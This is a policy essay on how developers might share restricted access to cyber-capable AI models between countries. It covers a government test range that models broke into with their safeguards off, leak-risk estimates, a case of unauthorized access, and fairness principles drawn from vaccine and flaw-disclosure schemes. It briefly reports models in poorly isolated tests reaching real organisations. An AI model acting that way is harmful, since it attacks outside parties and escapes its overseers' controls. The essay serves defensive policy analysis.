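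On 1 December UK AISI published the results of a much harder test, Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) described the test in detail the next day. UK AISI and the American security company SpecterOps built the range to simulate a fictional company that does sensitive research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate parts for office work, administration and research, and software on its machines looks for attacks. Nobody planted a route through it. The models received a computer connected to the network but no login. They had to recover a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research part, which would let them control the Windows machines there.

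GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's cyber range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

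The two Astra models guessed how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test their guesses, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only trying known tricks. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the findings support rating both models "Critical", OpenAI's threshold for models that can independently develop and carry out new attacks on protected targets.

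Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network in several ways. A fault in its router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside. UK AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and this may have made the goal easier to reach. The network also had no cloud services, real users or security staff to respond to alerts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes UK AISI's caution that a real attacker would first need to get into the network and then avoid or outpace anyone watching it.

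But many real networks lack such staff too. A small town hall may have nobody watching its systems at night. According to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026), the NCSC thinks Zero Energy was probably better protected than many company networks. The models might also have done better with a larger budget or a person steering them. They still seem to have limits on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category, Elite.

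UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with Astra, but a better one to what a thief could do with a trusted user's login, because trusted users have a model with fewer safeguards.

What a user can do with that login also grows after the developer has approved them. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If approval covers later versions, as foreign defenders need it to, the developer is trusting each user with models that nobody has tested yet.

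### The case for keeping the group small

These results support a strong argument against admitting many more users. The first partners in Project Glasswing maintain software that billions of people use, so their patches protect nearly everyone, while the thousandth member would mostly protect itself. But a thief could do as much damage with that member's login as with Apple's, because both give access to the same model. Each new member therefore tends to add less benefit than the last but about the same risk.

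Misuse is also hard to recognise, since a red team and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. If the developer cancels a stolen login after a day, the thief still has every exploit the model wrote before then. A single dishonest or careless applicant may be enough to cause a leak or misuse, even if most applicants are honest.

The argument is weaker where a new member has code that nobody else will examine, such as a national tax system. It also doesn't account for differences in how likely leaks are, whom they involve and whether the developer can stop them.

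### Five ways access can go wrong

| What happens | Does the risk grow with the number of users? | Does the user's country matter? | What can the developer do under hosted access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals a login | Yes | Little; the user's security matters more | Notice unusual use and cancel the login |
| An employee misuses or shares access | Yes, with the number of people | Somewhat; background checks and prosecution may be harder abroad | Keep records and cancel access |
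| A government uses defensive access for espionage | It depends on which governments have influence over users | A great deal | Very little, if the work looks like defence |
| A rival copies abilities from the answers | Somewhat; more accounts make it easier to hide | Somewhat; some countries have rival developers | Limit the volume and look for patterns |
| A thief takes the model itself | Hardly, because users receive no copy | Hardly | Nothing, once the weights are gone |

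Stolen logins are easier to guard against than dishonest employees. OpenAI requires Daybreak members to use a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in, and the key works equally well abroad. A dishonest employee already has the key, so the developer relies on the employer's background checks and on limits on the number of users, such as Anthropic's cap of 25 per team in its top tier.

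Espionage is the risk for which nationality matters most. Suppose a foreign agency asks the model to check a firewall it uses, and the model finds a flaw. The agency could protect its own machines without reporting the flaw, and its country's intelligence service could then use the flaw against other countries that run the same firewall. The developer would see only an authorised customer checking its own firewall. A government might also order a private company on its territory to hand over its findings. Requiring users to report every serious flaw to the software's maintainers within a fixed time would make this harder, but someone would have to check that they did.

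U.S. agencies have tested Mythos for espionage. A rule that excludes foreigners can protect American systems from foreign spies, but it does not protect a Brazilian ministry, for example, from American spying.

Distillation takes a very large number of requests, which a developer can notice. A rival can also get much of what it wants from the public version, so restricted access mainly adds working exploits and other answers the public version refuses to give.

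The worst outcome would be theft of the model's weights, because the thief could then use the model as freely as an open-weight one. UK AISI calls the risk of misuse from open-weight models irreversible. But a hosted model's weights are stored in the data centres of the developer and its cloud suppliers, so giving more banks access does not create more copies. The risk of theft would grow if allied governments received copies to run themselves.

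Monitoring has to be fast to be of much use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so someone who stole a login on Friday evening could complete about four attacks in a row by Monday morning, and more by running several at once. Privacy also makes monitoring harder, because Anthropic cannot open records that customers store themselves.

### The Discord case

The best-known case of unauthorised use began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private group on Discord, a chat service, had gained access to the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practice that hackers had earlier obtained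 from Mercor, an AI training company. The group was still using the model about two weeks later, though reportedly not for attacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. VKTR describes the group that reportedly gained access as one that tries to find and use unreleased AI models, and adds that nobody has publicly identified its members. Their nationality is therefore unknown.

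David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access through the first companies. He expected each addition to the group to make another leak more likely. That is reasonable in general, but this leak came through Anthropic's own contractor, not a Glasswing partner, so it could have happened even if the programme had only five members. Lindner also inferred that if a Discord group could break in, China must already have done so. He may be right about how weak the protection was, but he offered no evidence of a Chinese break-in.

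The case is better evidence about revocation than about nationality. Anthropic hosted the model, so it could have cut the group off at any time, but a developer can do this only if it notices the intruder. Two weeks would have been long enough for a hostile group to do serious damage. The June reports about a South Korean partner's links to China described no misuse.

Poorly isolated tests in 2026 also let models reach real organisations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes such incidents at American developers, and UK AISI has disclosed one of its own. Testers therefore need security requirements wherever they are based.

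### How the risk grows with the number of users

The chance of a serious leak rises with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independent of the others. The chance that none of *n* organisations has a leak that year is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Users | Chance of at least one serious leak in a year | Average number of leaks in a year |
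|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 5% | 0.05 |
| 200 | About 18% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | About 63% | 1 |

The 0.1% is invented, but however small the risk from each user, a large enough programme will probably have a leak. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With 100,000 users at a 0.1% risk each, there would be about 100 serious leaks a year. A programme of that size cannot rely on preventing every leak, so it also has to limit the damage each one can do.

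Users probably do not all carry the same risk. Suppose that 190 of 200 users are careful, with a yearly leak risk of 0.05% each, and the other ten are careless, with a risk of 2% each. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 26%. Removing the ten careless users lowers it to 9%, while removing 150 careful users instead lowers it only to 20%. In this example, who is admitted affects the risk far more than how many are admitted. Excluding foreign users would help a great deal if most of the ten careless users were foreign, but not if they were mostly American companies with poor security.

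The assumption that users' risks are independent is also doubtful. Many users rely on the same cloud companies, login services and contractors, and a break-in at one of these could expose hundreds of users together. In an extreme case, if a shared login service were the only possible source of a leak and had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the yearly risk would be 0.1% whether the programme had 50 users or 1,000, but a failure would expose all of them at once. Adding foreign users who rely on different suppliers might make a failure that exposes everyone less likely, but also create new ways for smaller failures to happen.

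The risk also depends on how many people at each organisation have access. Two hundred organisations with 25 users each have 5,000 users in total, the same as 50 organisations with 100 each. If most leaks come from individuals, a large American company that gives the model to thousands of engineers may be riskier than dozens of small foreign agencies.

The calculation also covers a whole year, but a leak does the most harm before attackers can get a comparable model by other means. If that takes four to seven months, as UK AISI's measurements suggest, the chance of a leak among 1,000 users in that time is 28% to 44%. The shorter period is right for judging access to a single model, but the yearly figure is better for a programme that covers every new version.

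### Replies to the case for caution

The most direct reply is that American users leak too. The first known intruders got in when Glasswing's members were almost all American, and a criminal abroad can steal a login from an American company remotely. Large American companies also employ many foreigners, whom the US government allowed to use Mythos 5 when it relaxed its June order. Limiting access to American organizations therefore does not make it safe. But foreign users could still be riskier, and even if they are not, each one adds some risk.

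Allied agencies could do part of the vetting. Germany's cyber agency can probably find out who owns a German software company more easily than Anthropic can, and German prosecutors can act if an employee sells access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) offers some precedent for trusting allies with sensitive models. It describes voluntary agreements with the US and UK testing bodies and praises allied governments' expertise in machine learning and national security. But a testing institute may not be the right body to vet applicants, because judging whether a model is dangerous requires different skills from judging whether a bank's staff are trustworthy.

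An allied agency might be too lenient in vetting its own country's companies because it would want them admitted. The developer could reduce this problem by setting the same security requirements in every country and checking a sample of the agency's decisions. Allied vetting does little to prevent espionage if the ally itself is the suspected spy, so the United States would have to judge that risk itself, country by country.

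The third reply is that delaying access also harms people. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the AI cyber threat was months away, according to Euronews' *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* (2026). In late November, an AI-assisted attack disabled several online systems of Britain's benefits department. Millions of people could not manage their benefits for days, Qubit reports. AI-assisted attacks have also targeted the European Commission, according to Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026).

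These attacks show that foreign public bodies are in danger now. They are weaker evidence that restricted access would have protected these bodies, because a scan with Mythos might not have found the weakness the attackers used. Access can also matter after an attack has begun. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams during an incident, when a refusal gives the attacker more time.

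Delaying access does not remove the danger. UK AISI thinks that in 2027 open-weight models may have abilities comparable to those seen in Zero Energy, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. A leak from a hosted programme brings some of that danger forward, while refusing access leaves defenders less time to prepare. Which does more harm depends on the user. A hospital that cannot fix the flaws it finds gains little from early access, so even a small risk may outweigh the benefit. A foreign power company with good security and its own unexamined software has much more to gain.

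### What would show that foreign users are riskier?

The best evidence would compare leaks per user in different countries. The users compared would have to be similar, such as a Belgian and an American bank of similar size, with the same access tier and similar security. Otherwise a higher rate abroad might only reflect smaller companies or older computers. The developer would also have to monitor both groups equally closely, because it will find more misuse among the users it monitors most.

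Serious leaks are probably too rare for a comparison of American and foreign users to show soon whether foreign users pose a higher risk. If 500 American users each had a 0.1% yearly risk of a leak and 500 foreign users each had twice that risk, there would be 1.5 leaks a year on average. A standard statistical test would need about 70 leaks to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than 40 years.

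Developers could learn faster from smaller failures, which are much more common. They can count suspicious logins, shared accounts and requests to attack systems the user has no permission to test. They could also hire specialists to send fake login pages to employees of American and foreign users and compare how many enter their passwords. Publishing the rates by country, without naming companies, would let outsiders check whether nationality predicts these failures after accounting for security practices. If it does not, developers can check those practices directly instead of using nationality as a substitute.

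Detecting espionage takes a different kind of evidence, because a competent intelligence service would pass all these tests. A strong sign would be an attack that used a flaw a programme member had found with the model and never reported. To trace it, investigators would have to match the exploit with the developer's records of what the model wrote. Anthropic's ordinary records go back only 30 days, so an agency that waited a few months before using the flaw might never be caught. Keeping records of serious findings for longer would help, but it would also create a store of unrepaired flaws that other spies would want to steal.

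## How could limited access be shared fairly between countries?

A developer that treated foreign and American applicants alike would still have to turn some away or make them wait, because each new user takes up computing power and staff time for vetting, and slightly raises the chance of a leak. Who should go first depends on what early access is for, so people who disagree about its purpose will also disagree about which allocation is fair.

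The disagreement is easier to follow with four hypothetical applicants for operational access: a global software vendor, a mid-sized European bank, the company that runs the power grid in a low-income country such as Malawi, and the cyber agency of a US ally. In this example, each can meet the developer's security requirements, though the grid company may need help.

### Six principles

One principle is to give access wherever it prevents the most harm. This favours software vendors, since one patch to a product protects its users in every country. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a November study of Project Glasswing, found that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws within six months, relative to Chinese firms, with the largest increase for high-impact flaws. There is also some evidence that some firms without access benefited, because researchers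 whose work the model had displaced moved on to other code.

Disclosing a flaw does not necessarily prevent an attack, and Chinese firms differ from Glasswing members in ways other than access to Mythos. Outside researchers can also shift only to code they can obtain, which excludes the bank's own programs and probably much of the grid's. The study supports giving vendors access first, but it offers little evidence about who should get it next.

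The allied agency is a good candidate if it scans software for many other organisations. A failure of Malawi's grid could leave millions of people without power, but the model can prevent this only if the company can repair the flaws the model finds. The bank probably comes last, because an attack on it would hurt fewer people. The order also depends on how the developer measures harm. A day without electricity costs far more in Germany than in Malawi, so measuring harm in dollars would favour rich countries even where fewer people suffered.

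If access is allocated by need, the grid ranks first and the vendor, which has a large security team, ranks last. The agency ranks above the bank if it works for hospitals and town halls that have no specialists. But those who most need help may not need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that basic security failings, such as default passwords and unpatched systems, still account for most successful break-ins. If that is true of the grid, its need is a reason to send engineers before providing access to a model.

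Equal standing of states would give every country the same claim, much as each has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. With 200 places, each of the 193 member states would get one, so India's 1.4 billion people would have the same access as Tuvalu's roughly 10,000, which is hard to defend as fairness between people. A weaker version is more plausible. It would ensure that every state has at least one public body that can get its essential systems scanned, and other principles would decide the rest. The grid and the agency would then have equal claims, and the vendor would come last because its home country already has many members.

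Joachim Nagel's demand that all relevant institutions have access is based on fair competition between firms. This principle supports giving access to the bank, which competes for customers with American lenders that have Mythos, and it would support the vendor if a rival had been admitted first. It doesn't help the grid or the agency, which have no competitors. It also can't justify early access by itself, because a developer could treat all banks equally by refusing them all. In practice, it is useful for deciding timing, since it implies that firms competing in the same market should get access at about the same time. But making the first bank wait until the others are ready leaves its customers exposed for longer.

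Reciprocity means rewarding those who give something back, for example by sharing intelligence about attacks or testing a developer's safeguards. The allied agency has the best claim, and the vendor comes next because its patches help everyone. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan reflects a similar view when it describes the threat as one facing "the United States and its allies". Allies may doubt how much this is worth after the June shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that allied businesses and government users had no remedy for it under their contracts.

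Alliances are also a poor guide to where attacks come from. Criminals often take over badly protected machines in one country and use them to attack another, so a hijacked router in Brazil can endanger a hospital in Ohio. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to help some countries that offer it nothing in return.

Finally, one may hold that the developer has a right to choose its customers, as most companies do. It pays for the computing power and has to deal with the consequences if a customer misuses the model. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access should grow with trust and safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, the company thinks it is a mistake to restrict such models to a limited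 group of approved partners. But a company that chooses to give many defenders access can later withdraw it.

Laws often limit a company's right to choose its customers when its product is essential and there are few suppliers. In many countries, an electricity company can't refuse to connect a household because it dislikes the owner. How far this applies to Mythos depends on what else a refused applicant could use. In April 2026 there was almost nothing comparable, but by the autumn there were OpenAI's models and GLM-5.3. The case for limiting a developer's discretion is therefore strongest in the first months after a large jump in ability.

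The table ranks the four applicants under each principle, with 1 for the strongest claim and an equals sign for a tie. The ranks are rough judgements. The right to choose customers doesn't imply a ranking, so the last row is based on what is publicly known of Anthropic's choices in 2026. It admitted big vendors in April and several foreign agencies in June, while most large British banks were still waiting in July.

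| Principle | Global vendor | European bank | Low-income country's grid | Allied cyber agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest harm prevented | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Greatest need | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal standing of states | 4 | 3 | 1= | 1= |
| Fair competition | 1= | 1= | 3= | 3= |
| Reciprocity among allies | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Developer's choice | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The agency comes first or second under every principle except fair competition, so people with very different ideas of fairness could agree to admit it early. It ranks high on harm and need only if it scans software for others. If it used the model only for its own offices, it would probably fall below the grid on harm and below the bank on need. The principles disagree most about the vendor and the grid, where the known allocation is also most uneven, since no power company in a low-income country is publicly known to have access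 to Mythos.

### What the differential access framework leaves out

Differential access means deliberately giving defenders more, or earlier, access to a capability than others. In 2025, with support from UK AISI, researchers developed this idea into a framework for developers. The developer first rates a model's cyber abilities on a scale from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the higher score counts. The developer then decides what it wants to achieve, assesses possible users, and picks one of three approaches:

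- **Promote access**, for models with modest abilities. The developer offers the model widely and may add subsidies or technical help so that defenders actually adopt it.
- **Manage access**, for riskier models. The developer verifies users and gives the most trusted ones more abilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their tiers.
- **Deny by default**, for models that could give an ordinary criminal the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders can use the model, though others may benefit from its findings.

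The framework sorts defenders by how much depends on them and by their maturity, meaning how secure they are and how well they could use the model. Keystone defenders, such as Apple, Microsoft and the large cloud companies, score high on both. Critical actors with weak security, such as many water and power companies, matter just as much but would struggle to use the model. Force multipliers, such as independent researchers and universities, are less critical but can find flaws that affect many others. The framework gives priority to the first two groups. If misuse rose sharply, it would withdraw dangerous abilities from force multipliers first, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

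For power companies, the framework recommends working through their suppliers, such as the makers of control equipment and the security firms that monitor their networks. It also recommends starting with badly configured systems. It reviews five well-known attacks on infrastructure, including those on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, and judges that all five succeeded mainly because of configuration mistakes such as missing login checks and poor separation between networks. A supplier could look for these mistakes at dozens of power companies without giving any of the companies the model.

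Three of the four applicants fit the framework's categories easily. The vendor and the allied agency are both keystone defenders, and the framework's examples include Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The grid is a critical actor with weak security. The bank does not clearly fit any of the categories. It is mature enough to use the model, but few other organisations depend on its code, and it is a force multiplier only if it shares what it finds.

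The framework has no rule for dividing access between countries. A company's reach across borders counts in its favour, while ties to hostile countries count against it. The framework also notes that open access can strengthen allies and that badly designed tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. But it doesn't specify whose dependence makes an organisation critical. If a developer ranks organisations by how much the world depends on them, Malawi's grid will rank below a popular app. If it ranks them by how much their own country depends on them, the grid belongs at the top of Malawi's list, and the developer then needs a way to compare the lists of 193 countries. The six principles are competing ways to make that comparison, and the framework can be combined with any of them.

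### What pandemics suggest

Governments have faced a similar problem with vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample, and expected that Indonesians would be unable to afford the vaccine.

WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to keep sharing samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts before any pandemic begins, typically promising the WHO about a tenth of their pandemic vaccine, partly as a gift and partly at an affordable price. Companies also help pay for laboratories and preparation in poorer countries.

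The advantage of this design is that companies make their promises before anyone is competing for doses. But no flu pandemic has tested the promises since 2011, and they cover only flu, so they didn't apply to COVID-19 vaccines.

The WHO and two health organisations, Gavi and CEPI, had to set up COVAX in 2020, in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic. COVAX bought vaccines jointly for many countries. It planned to treat participating countries equally at first, supplying each at a similar pace with enough for up to a fifth of its people. After that, it would favour countries at greater risk.

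But rich countries had bought most of the early supply directly from the manufacturers. In the spring of 2021 India, the home of COVAX's largest supplier, restricted exports because its own people were dying. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year but delivered slightly less than half. It had delivered nearly two billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023, and its organisers estimate that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. Most of the benefit came after the richest countries had vaccinated their own people.

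Two of these lessons apply fairly directly to AI. The supplier's home government may stop exports in an emergency, whatever the supplier has promised, as the United States did in June 2026. An agreement made before a new model appears will probably be worth more than one negotiated afterwards, when the developer has already promised its computing power to others.

Access to AI differs from access to vaccines in other ways. A vaccine dose protects one person, but one patch can protect everyone who uses the software. Giving a vendor early access can therefore help Malawi in a way that vaccinating Americans first mostly could not. A stolen login to Mythos is also useful for attacks, while a stolen vaccine can't be turned into a weapon. Finally, Indonesia had something that vaccine makers needed, whereas Anthropic can build its next model without the malware samples or attack reports that a poor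 country could offer.

### What advance notice of flaws suggests

The software industry has its own tradition of unequal access, because people who find a serious flaw usually tell some companies before the public. In June 2017, Google's researchers warned the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about weaknesses in the design of most modern processors, now known as Spectre and Meltdown. Over the next seven months, a small group of large companies also learned of them. When the news came out in January 2018, six days earlier than planned, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already protected many of their customers.

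Smaller cloud companies and the OpenBSD project learned of the flaws only when the public did, so they had to start from nothing. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team beforehand, although it had reportedly told some large Chinese customers. The group told early reflected commercial reach rather than alliances between countries, and it protected very many people quickly. But a company's place in it depended largely on whether Intel or Google considered it an important partner.

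Linux distributors, who package the operating system for users, have a more open arrangement. They share a private mailing list on which researchers can report a flaw up to 14 days before publication. Any distributor can apply under published conditions, such as having users outside its own organisation and a record of fixing flaws quickly. Members are expected to help with the list's work. A small European project can qualify on the same terms as an American company. Users can't join, so a hospital that runs Linux has to wait for its distributor's patch.

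The mailing list works partly because a leak does limited damage. If one member talks, attackers learn about one flaw a few days early, but someone with a stolen login to a model can keep finding flaws until the developer notices. The list is therefore good evidence that published conditions can work across borders, but weaker evidence that a model's developer could be as relaxed about whom it admits.

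### Six designs

Governments and developers could share access in several ways, and most of these ways can be combined.

| Design | Cost | Security | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cyber agencies | A skilled team in every country | Few users, but some agencies may use flaws for spying | Public services in countries with a capable agency |
| A regional centre that scans for others | One shared team, plus agreement on whose software comes first | Very few users, but one place holds many countries' flaws | Small countries |
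| Scanning as a service | High for the provider, who also has to be paid | Clients never touch the model, but the provider sees their code | Organisations without specialists |
| Reserved places | Low, though some places may stand empty | Depends on applying the same checks to everyone | Countries without large software companies |
| Published criteria with appeal | Moderate, mainly for reviewers | Dishonest applicants learn what to fake | Well-run companies without connections, such as the bank |
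| An independent allocating body | High, with years of negotiation | More people see sensitive applications | Countries with little bargaining power |

National agencies are the easiest place to start, since many already exist and developers already deal with them. In April OpenAI promised to extend its cyber programme to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. It named the federal, state and local levels, which fit the United States better than most other countries. But a foreign agency could do the same defensive work for its own country's hospitals and benefits offices. CERT Polska's findings in MikroTik's routers indicate that such a team can also help people far outside its own country.

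Other countries need to trust that an agency won't use the flaws it finds for spying, so a developer could give access only to agencies with a purely defensive role. A bank may not want even its own government to read its code, so this design helps private companies less than public services.

A regional centre would suit countries that can't staff their own team. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling capability by region, and the Eclipse Foundation argues that isolated national responses will not be enough and that Europe needs shared capacity to find flaws, fix them and install the repairs. A centre could teach its methods to member countries, and it could keep working if it lost access to a model, because the methods would also work with other models.

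The EU already has parts of such a centre. Its Cybersecurity Reserve is a pool of private security companies that member states can call on, and the European Commission's Action Plan encourages them to use it for vulnerability scanning and automated break-in tests as well as for emergencies. The plan also includes a pilot in which governments and companies lend skilled people or AI tools to important open-source projects. Sharing the results may be harder than producing them. In ENISA's latest index, critical organisations scored 26.3 out of 100 for exchanging information with their peers, according to Help Net Security, and 23 of the 27 member states were at the "developing" level.

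Africa and Latin America would need more outside money to do the same. A centre there would also have to decide whose software to scan first. If the members that pay most always go first, the centre will repeat the problem it was meant to solve. One simple rule would be to scan each country's most important public system before scanning a second system for any country.

Scanning as a service goes further, because the client doesn't need access to the model at all. OpenAI's Daybreak partner programme lets security companies build OpenAI's models into products and services that defenders already use. The differential access framework describes a stricter version for the most dangerous models, in which the developer or a government runs simulated attacks on a client's systems and reports the weaknesses. This would suit the grid well, because it needs a list of urgent repairs more than direct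 access to the model. Without a subsidy, such a service could still be too expensive for the organisations that need it most. The provider would also need access to the grid's systems, which a Malawian minister might reasonably hesitate to give to a company with ties to a foreign intelligence service.

Reserving places would follow the flu agreement's approach of promising a share in advance. A developer might set aside a tenth of each new programme, or 20 places out of 200, for countries that have no members yet. It could offer any places still empty after 60 days to others on the waiting list. Reserving a tenth of the computing power would make more sense than reserving a tenth of the places, since an organisation with a tiny usage limit can do little with its access. The main objection is that some of these places would otherwise go to vendors whose patches reach more people. That loss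 should be small when the programme is large, because the next vendor in line will usually matter much less than Apple or Microsoft.

Publishing criteria takes little effort and is already partly under way. Anthropic's verification programme has published criteria, and the Commission's planned Blueprint would add a European set. Rejected applicants still lack a way to appeal to someone other than the developer. Anthropic lets them reapply after a week, but it judges the new application itself. An outside reviewer could check whether the developer had applied its own rules, and ask for a reason that doesn't reveal secret intelligence, such as "weak login security" or "unclear ownership".

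An appeal has to be quick. If open-weight models catch up within 122 to 214 days, as UK AISI's measurements suggest, an appeal that takes 90 days uses up between 42% and 74% of the head start. A limit of two or three weeks would be more useful than an elaborate procedure. Even a quick appeal would not help an applicant the US government had blocked, unless the government had also agreed to answer the reviewer.

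An independent body could allocate access by need more consistently than a company that also wants to sell its product. But the flu agreement came about four years after Indonesia's refusal, and developers will release and replace several generations of models in a similar period. The body would also need the consent of the developers and the US government, neither of which has an obvious reason to give up control. A more realistic version would be a small panel that ranks applications for the reserved places and publishes its reasons, while the developer keeps the final decision. Everyone could then at least see if the developer often rejected the panel's choices.

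No single design works for all four applicants. The vendor and the agency can use the model directly. Published criteria would help the bank most, and a regional centre or a subsidised service would probably help the grid more than a place of its own. Because the principles lead to the same conclusion about allied agencies, a developer could first admit agencies that scan on behalf of others, on the condition that they help countries without such an agency.

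### When access is worth little

In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated COVID-19 vaccine doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. Some countries also lacked the refrigerators to store them. Something similar can happen with AI models. ENISA received Mythos 5 at about the time the model's successor came out, and an agency without enough money or staff may barely use a model it receives.

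A hypothetical national agency wants to scan 20 public systems once a year, each with a million lines of code, or about 10 million tokens. For each system, the model reads the code 100 times as it tests for possible vulnerabilities, and writes 50 million tokens. At November's prices for Mythos 5.2, the reading costs $8,000 and the writing $2,000, so each scan costs $10,000 and all 20 cost $200,000 a year.

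Suppose that each scan produces 100 suspected flaws and that an engineer needs a day to check each one. Checking the results of 20 scans would take 2,000 working days, or about nine engineers working full time for a year, before anyone had repaired anything. In a rich country, their salaries would cost several times as much as the model. In Malawi, salaries are lower but the model's price is the same, so credits would help more there. The agency would still have to find nine engineers, however, and those it trains may soon leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

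The model's bill is the easier cost to reduce. OpenAI advises defenders to use cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. If a model at a tenth of the price did four fifths of the agency's scanning, the bill would fall from $200,000 to $56,000. But the agency would still have about as many suspected flaws to check, and perhaps more false alarms. It would do better to scan fewer systems and repair them than to collect 2,000 reports its staff don't have time to read.

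Computing power is also scarce, and money can't always buy more of it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the world's frontier computing power. When demand is high, a developer may limit how much each customer can use, and a small agency has no data centre of its own. A promise of access should therefore state how much use it includes and for how long.

An offer to Malawi's grid operator might be fair even if it didn't include a login. A regional team could scan the operator's most important systems, check the findings and send two engineers for a few months to make the repairs with the operator's staff. That would cost more than adding the operator to a list of partners, but it would leave fewer flaws for an attacker to use.
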